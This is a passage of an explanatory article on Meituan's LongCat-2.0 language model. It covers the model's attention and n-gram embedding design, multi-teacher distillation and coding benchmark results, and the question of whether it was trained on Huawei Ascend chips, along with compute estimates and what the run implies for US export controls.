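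Hierarchical indexing is also often turned off. It was slower than the plain indexer on texts of 128,000 tokens or less, so Meituan's speed tests used it only for reading inputs of at least 256,000 tokens and never for generating output. Nugraha quotes the launch post as saying LongCat-2.0 has it "enabled for selected ultra-long-context tasks". For other requests, the number of scores still grows with the square of the text's length, at about half of DeepSeek's total.

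With the three changes, the 69-billion-parameter model read text 1.4 to 3.6 times as fast as with DeepSeek's method, and wrote it 1.25 to 1.4 times as fast. The largest gains over full attention were in training. On million-token texts, an attention layer with the changes trained 7.7 times as fast as one with full attention, although it was slower on 32,000-token texts. These savings made it practical to train LongCat-2.0 on million-token texts, which total hundreds of billions of tokens according to the model card.

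### N-gram embeddings

Before its first layer, a model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. Ordinarily, a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. LongCat-2.0 adds a second embedding that depends on both the token and the tokens just before it. Such a run of *n* consecutive tokens is called an n-gram, and Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the launch post, gives *n* as 5.

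Suppose the Python code `for i in range(` is split into the five tokens `for`, `i`, `in`, `range` and `(`. The bracket's ordinary embedding is the same here as in `print(` or in an English sentence. The n-gram embedding is assigned to the whole sequence, so the model starts with the information that this bracket opens the range of a loop, which it would otherwise have to compute in its attention layers.

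A table with a row for every possible sequence would be too large to store, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ sequences of five. Instead, the model uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any sequence into a row number. According to *Flash Lite*, a web page about an earlier LongCat model with the same feature, the model then combines the numbers in that row with the token's ordinary embedding. The hash function sometimes gives unrelated sequences the same row number, and the design reduces these collisions by splitting the table into several smaller ones.

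These tables hold 135 billion of LongCat-2.0's parameters but add little computation, since the model reads only a few rows for each token. Adding experts also enlarges a model without much extra computation per token, but Meituan argues that this had stopped producing worthwhile gains because about 97% of the parameters already go unused for any given token.

Meituan also limits the size of the tables. Tabbit reports that they should make up less than 10% of all parameters, and that in Meituan's experiments their advantage disappeared above 50%. They make up about 8% of LongCat-2.0's parameters. In the earlier LongCat-Flash-Lite, n-gram tables accounted for 31.4 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters, or 46%.

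*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), the paper that introduced LongCat-Flash-Lite, tests the idea directly. LongCat-Flash-Lite's developers trained a second model of the same total size with extra experts instead of the embedding tables. The model with the tables performed better. Meituan has published no such comparison at the size of LongCat-2.0.

### Three teachers and one student

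After the main training, on more than 35 trillion tokens, Meituan trained three specialists. i-SCOOP describes what each one covers:

- The agent teacher uses tools, corrects its own mistakes and avoids repeating the same call in a loop.
- The reasoning teacher solves problems in mathematics and science.
- The interaction teacher follows instructions, avoids making things up and keeps to safety limits.

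Meituan then combined their abilities in one student model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's prediction for each token, so it practices recovering from its own mistakes. It would get little of this practice from text the teacher wrote, because the teacher rarely makes the same mistakes.

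Meituan does not appear to have published its exact loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual loss for this method is

*L* = E [ Σₜ *D*( *S*ₜ ‖ *T*ₜ ) ].

*S*ₜ is the student's probability distribution for its next token at step *t*, and *T*ₜ is the distribution of the teacher for that kind of task. *D* is the KL divergence, as in the indexer's training, and E is the average over texts the student generates.

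Suppose the student is repairing the bill-splitting program and has just edited the wrong file. It gives a probability of 0.6 to making another edit and 0.4 to running the tests, while the agent teacher gives 0.2 and 0.8. This step adds

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.38

to the loss. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the contribution falls to 0.03. The student has become more likely to run the tests, which would reveal the mistake. A reward for passing the hidden tests would come only at the end of the attempt and wouldn't show which step went wrong.

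SiliconFlow instead says that the agent, reasoning and interaction groups stay separate and that a gate chooses between them for each task. The evidence favours a single student model. The method's name means distillation into one model, and i-SCOOP describes the three specialists as fused into the model that developers use. kernelpool's inventory of the released weights also lists no such gate, only the routers that select experts for each token. The word "expert" may have caused the confusion, since it can mean either a specialist teacher or one of the small networks inside a layer.

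Others used the method before Meituan. The paper *MOPD* reports that the method worked better than existing ways of training one model in several fields when tested on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The developers of another large model, MiMo-V2-Flash, have also used it.

### What could explain the coding scores

The attention method is the only one of these features for which Meituan has published a controlled test on coding that covers more than one model size. Zan and colleagues took two earlier LongCat models and trained each with full attention and with LongCat Sparse Attention:

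| Test | 69B, full | 69B, sparse | 560B, full | 560B, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 86.6 | 86.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| MBPP+ | 78.3 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.2 | 41.9 | 80.4 | 79.7 |

The differences are at most about 1.2 points and go in both directions. Sparse attention therefore reduced the models' computation without noticeably changing how well they program. All three tests consist of short, self-contained exercises, so they provide little evidence about repairs that require reading a whole project.

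Agent tests come closer to the benchmarks in Meituan's July comparison. Zan and colleagues report them for LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, a 69-billion-parameter model with the new attention, and compare it with the original LongCat-Flash-Lite:

| Test | Original | Sparse | Sparse, with hierarchical indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.4 | 68.2 | 65.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | – | 40.6 | 39.4 |
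| SWE-bench Multilingual | 38.1 | 59.3 | 56.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 32.6 |

The new model gained 13.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 21.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, more likely from the new training than from the new attention. Meituan had updated the training data for long texts and extended the context from 128,000 tokens to a million, while changing only the attention had made no clear difference in the controlled test. Some of the gain may also come from different test conditions, because the original model's scores are from its own earlier report. The new training did not help on Terminal-Bench.

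Hierarchical indexing lowered all four scores. Together, the drops amount to 35 fewer solved tasks out of 1,620, or about 1.3 standard errors, so they could be chance. In any text shorter than about 131,000 tokens, hierarchical indexing keeps every page and so selects the same tokens as the plain indexer. Yet the score on MATH500, a set of short mathematics problems, rose by a point when Meituan switched it on, so some of the variation in scores is certainly chance.

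LongCat-2.0 has the same kind of attention and n-gram embeddings as LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, so these features can't explain why it scores about 19 points higher on SWE-bench Pro and 18 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. LongCat-2.0 also has 23 times as many parameters, uses about 16 times as many per token, and was trained differently. Nothing published separates the effect of size from that of training.

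The agent teacher is the feature most obviously connected to coding, because it was trained to use tools and recover from errors. But Meituan has not published LongCat-2.0's scores before distillation or the scores of a student trained without that teacher, either of which would show how much the teacher contributed.

Little is known about LongCat-2.0's training data either, and the amount of code and number of practice repairs in it are not public. For LongCat-Flash, Meituan described a training stage for reasoning and coding, and several AI agents that worked together to create new practice tasks. The agents could make a task harder by requiring more information processing, a more complex set of tools or more interaction with the user. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a later model that largely kept this main training and added practice on long agent tasks in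 varied environments. LongCat-2.0 was probably trained in a similar way.

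## Training on chips other than Nvidia's

LongCat-2.0's coding scores drew attention mainly because of the hardware behind them. Meituan says it trained the model, and now serves it, entirely on non-Nvidia AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic that language models need), and that it used more than 50,000 of them. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so avoiding Nvidia is not unusual in itself. LongCat-2.0 was news because a Chinese company had done this under US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

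LongCat-2.0 is usually contrasted with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about the same size. Shen reports that DeepSeek used Chinese chips only for serving, whereas Meituan also used them for pre-training. Training is harder because tens of thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, published in the newsletter xyzlabs, quotes a developer who compared earlier Chinese efforts to building a house elsewhere and using domestic chips to decorate it.

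### What Meituan said about the chips

Meituan described the hardware differently in English and Chinese. Nugraha found that the English launch post never uses the words "domestic", "China" or "Chinese", and the English model card refers only to "alternative hardware platforms". In the Chinese announcement, as DoNews reported it, Meituan said the cluster was domestic. Neither version names a supplier.

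The best evidence that LongCat-2.0 was trained on Huawei's chips comes from Meituan's WeChat post. According to Shen, Meituan wrote that it had used the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL), which passes data between Huawei's chips, to make training more stable. Nugraha also lists a published recipe for serving LongCat-2.0 on 192 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but that isn't evidence of which chips it was trained on.

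The chip model, the Ascend 910C, is a guess by outsiders. A Hacker News commenter suggested it on launch day, and xyzlabs traces the widely repeated "50,000 Ascend 910C" to Chinese media and community inference. The size of Meituan's superpods supports the guess. Each has up to 48 machines, and if each machine holds eight chips, a full superpod has 384, the same number as CloudMatrix 384, the Ascend system Huawei introduced in 2025.

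Memory is a problem for this theory. Meituan says its chips have much less than the 80 gigabytes in an Nvidia H800, but Epoch AI lists the 910C with 128 gigabytes. Both statements could be true if Meituan counted each of the 910C's two processor dies as a separate device with 64 gigabytes. In that case, "50,000 chips" might mean 25,000 complete 910Cs.

There is better evidence for the number of chips than for which chip was used. The launch post puts the number at "over 50K AI ASICs", meaning chips designed for one kind of work, and an unnamed source told GMT8 Press in April that the cluster had 50,000 to 60,000. But the post also mentions "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", which Nugraha points out cannot be literally true. Even 10,000 full superpods would contain 480,000 machines with eight chips each. That is 3.8 million chips, more than Epoch AI estimates Huawei will have produced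 in 2025 and 2026 combined.

Another Hacker News commenter suspected that Meituan had reused DeepSeek V4's weights, which would have required far less computation. The dates make this unlikely, because Meituan opened its preview on the day DeepSeek released V4. The designs also differ, for example in LongCat-2.0's n-gram tables. Still, no outsider has audited the training run, and no one can tell from the released weights which chips were used to train the model.

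### How long the training took

Reports differ on how much text Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. DoNews and 王 (2026), in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, give 30 trillion tokens, while the model card gives more than 35 trillion. DoNews wrote "more than 30 trillion", so its figure may be a less precise version of the card's.

According to the model card, training took "millions of accelerator-days". An early version used accelerator-hours, but by 26 July a Chinese copy used days, which fits the other figures better. DoNews reports a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day. At one trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, and 50,000 chips running for 35 days is 1.75 million accelerator-days. Two million accelerator-hours would be only 40 hours on the same chips, but pre-training took more than a month, according to Tabbit's summary of the launch post.

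### Splitting the model across chips

LongCat-2.0's weights take up 3.55 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so storing them requires at least 45 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs several times more memory because the chips also hold intermediate results, the corrections to each weight, and a running record that the optimizer uses to set the size of those corrections.

Meituan therefore divided the work in six ways at once, which Tabbit lists:

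| Kind of parallelism | What each chip or group of chips gets |
|---|---|
| Data | Different texts, with its own copy of the model |
| Pipeline | Different layers |
| Tensor | Part of a single matrix multiplication |
| Expert | Different experts |
| Context | A different stretch of one long text |
| Embedding | Part of the n-gram tables |

The sixth kind is specific to this design. At 16-bit precision, the n-gram tables alone take 270 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Context parallelism went beyond 512 ways. Splitting a text of about a million tokens 512 ways leaves about 2,000 tokens in each part.

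Every way of splitting training across chips creates traffic between them. Chips that share a matrix multiplication must exchange results within every layer, while separate copies of the model only need to combine their corrections once per training step. Engineers usually keep the heaviest traffic on the fastest connections. In Meituan's cluster, these are inside the superpods, where all the machines connect directly to each other. Tabbit reports that the superpods raised training speed by about 30%.

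Meituan also saved memory by:

- dividing the optimizer's record among the copies of the model instead of storing it in full with each one;
- discarding some intermediate results and computing them again when needed;
- moving data off a chip automatically when its memory ran out;
- sending padding, the filler tokens that even out text lengths, to the zero-computation experts.

### Reproducible arithmetic

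Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the numbers can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. So two runs of the same training step can give slightly different results when thousands of chips add up their corrections in whatever order those arrive.

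Meituan wrote deterministic operators, routines that always add in the same order. The *LongCat Flash Chat* model card, for its 2025 model, says the company did this to make experiments exactly repeatable and to detect silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. With these operators, two runs of the same step should match to the last bit, so any difference points to a fault.

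LongCat-2.0's training software computes long sums by adding numbers in pairs, then adding those totals in pairs, and so on. With 1,024 numbers, each one goes through ten additions, whereas in a running total the first number goes through 1,023. Less rounding error accumulates over ten additions than over 1,023. The software also checks for bit flips, where a stored 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse.

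### Recovery from faults

Chips fail often in a cluster this large. If each chip failed once every five years on average, 50,000 chips would have about 27 failures a day. A single failure can stall a whole training step because the other chips have to wait for the missing result.

DoNews reports that Meituan cut the daily fault rate by more than 70%, which would leave about eight failures a day in this invented example. Meituan's software handles errors in HCCL, finds the faulty part, redirects traffic and restarts the work, using fewer chips if necessary. Engineers stress-test repaired connections before using them again.

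According to the model card, training had "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction errors, and developers often respond by rolling back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Training for more than a month without these problems would suggest that the chips' arithmetic was reliable, but Meituan has not published the training curve.

### Reported gains and LongCat-2.5

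Meituan compared its optimized systems only with less optimized versions of its own:

| Model | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Over 35% more training throughput | A "naive implementation" |
| LongCat-2.0 | About 30% more from superpods | Not given |
| LongCat-2.0 | Fault rate down over 70% | Not given |
| LongCat-2.0 | Utilization up "1.5 times" | Not given |
| LongCat-2.5 | 86% more training throughput per chip | Ordinary data parallelism |
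| LongCat-2.5 | About 40% more serving throughput | 8-bit serving |

These gains can't simply be combined. The 30% from superpods may be part of the 35%. Utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that training uses, normally rises in step with throughput, so the 35% and the "1.5 times" probably have different baselines. A naive implementation is also an easy baseline to beat. None of the figures compares the system with an Nvidia cluster.

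秦 reports that Meituan also trained LongCat-2.5, released in November, entirely on domestic chips. Its training included several trillion tokens of long text, up from hundreds of billions for LongCat-2.0, in sequences of up to a million tokens. According to 智东西, the chips still had less than 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The 86% gain applies only to fine-tuning on long texts, so LongCat-2.5's training as a whole didn't necessarily run 86% faster. In the baseline, each data-parallel worker keeps its own copy of the parameters. Meituan's version divides them among the chips and keeps most of the resulting traffic inside a superpod. It also makes extra copies of experts as demand changes and processes images outside the main training computation.

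To serve LongCat-2.5, Meituan stores the experts' weights and the numbers passing through them in 4 bits each, which allows only 16 values. 秦 reports that the model did about as well as before on the tasks Meituan checked. Compared with the 8-bit version, users waited about 16% less for the first token and 20% less for each later token.

### An estimate of the computation

A standard rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at

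*C* = 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters used per token and *D* the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about twice as many operations when training works out the corrections, which makes six. For LongCat-2.0 this gives

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

operations, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ with 30 trillion tokens. The rule leaves out the extra cost of attention in long texts, repeated calculations, failed experiments and the later training with three teachers.

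At a trillion tokens a day, the cluster performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, or 67 trillion per chip if it had 50,000 chips. Nvidia's H100 can theoretically perform about 1,000 trillion a second at 16-bit precision. At a typical utilization of 40%, it would do six times as much work as one of Meituan's chips.

This estimate is hard to reconcile with the popular account of the hardware. Epoch AI's production figures imply that a 910C has about 80% of an H100's computing power on paper, so 67 trillion operations would be only about 8% utilization. xyzlabs reports more than 30%. If Meituan counted each die as a chip, utilization rises to 17%, still well below that figure. If training had been fast enough to reach 30%, 35 trillion tokens would not have taken more than a month. Meituan may have used weaker chips than the 910C, or only part of the cluster at a time.

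The run shows that the chips and their software could sustain about 10²⁵ operations of training and produce a working model. It does not show what the chips cost, how much power they used or how much engineering time they took. The coding scores add little evidence about the chips, because any chips that did the same arithmetic accurately enough would have produced a similar model. A lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is much stronger evidence about Meituan's data and training methods than about the speed of its hardware.

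### What it means for export controls

The consultancy Trivium China called LongCat-2.0 a milestone and the largest model yet to complete full training on Chinese-made chips (*Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips*, 2026). Hanchi Sun, a PhD researcher cited by TechRadar, called it a first. 王 argues that the run proves very large domestic clusters are usable in practice, and that a company gains some control over its costs when it no longer depends on one foreign supplier.

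王 also dates Meituan's work on domestic chips to 2023, when Chinese companies struggled to get the best foreign ones. By this account, the controls helped create a large customer for Nvidia's Chinese competitors. One Hacker News commenter noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, does not doubt Huawei's abilities either, but conceded that Huang has a commercial interest in the question.

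Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei supports the opposite view, that the controls still limit China severely. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

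Meituan's cluster is small by comparison. Even 50,000 complete 910Cs would equal about 40,000 H100s, or less than 0.2% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. They would also be about 6% of the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025, so one training run of this size is weak evidence of how many Chinese companies could do the same.

The chips may not have been entirely Chinese-made, either. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Meituan did use 910Cs, its training run depended partly on foreign components that export controls are meant to keep out of China.

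The two sides disagree mostly about what the controls are for. If the aim was to stop any Chinese company from training a model of this size without Nvidia, LongCat-2.0 is strong evidence that the controls failed. If the aim was to limit how many such models Chinese companies can train, and how much larger the next ones can be, Epoch AI's production estimates matter more than one successful run. LongCat-2.5 doesn't settle the question, because it has the same number of parameters and Meituan could have trained it on the same chips. A much larger model trained on chips with Chinese-made memory would be a better test.
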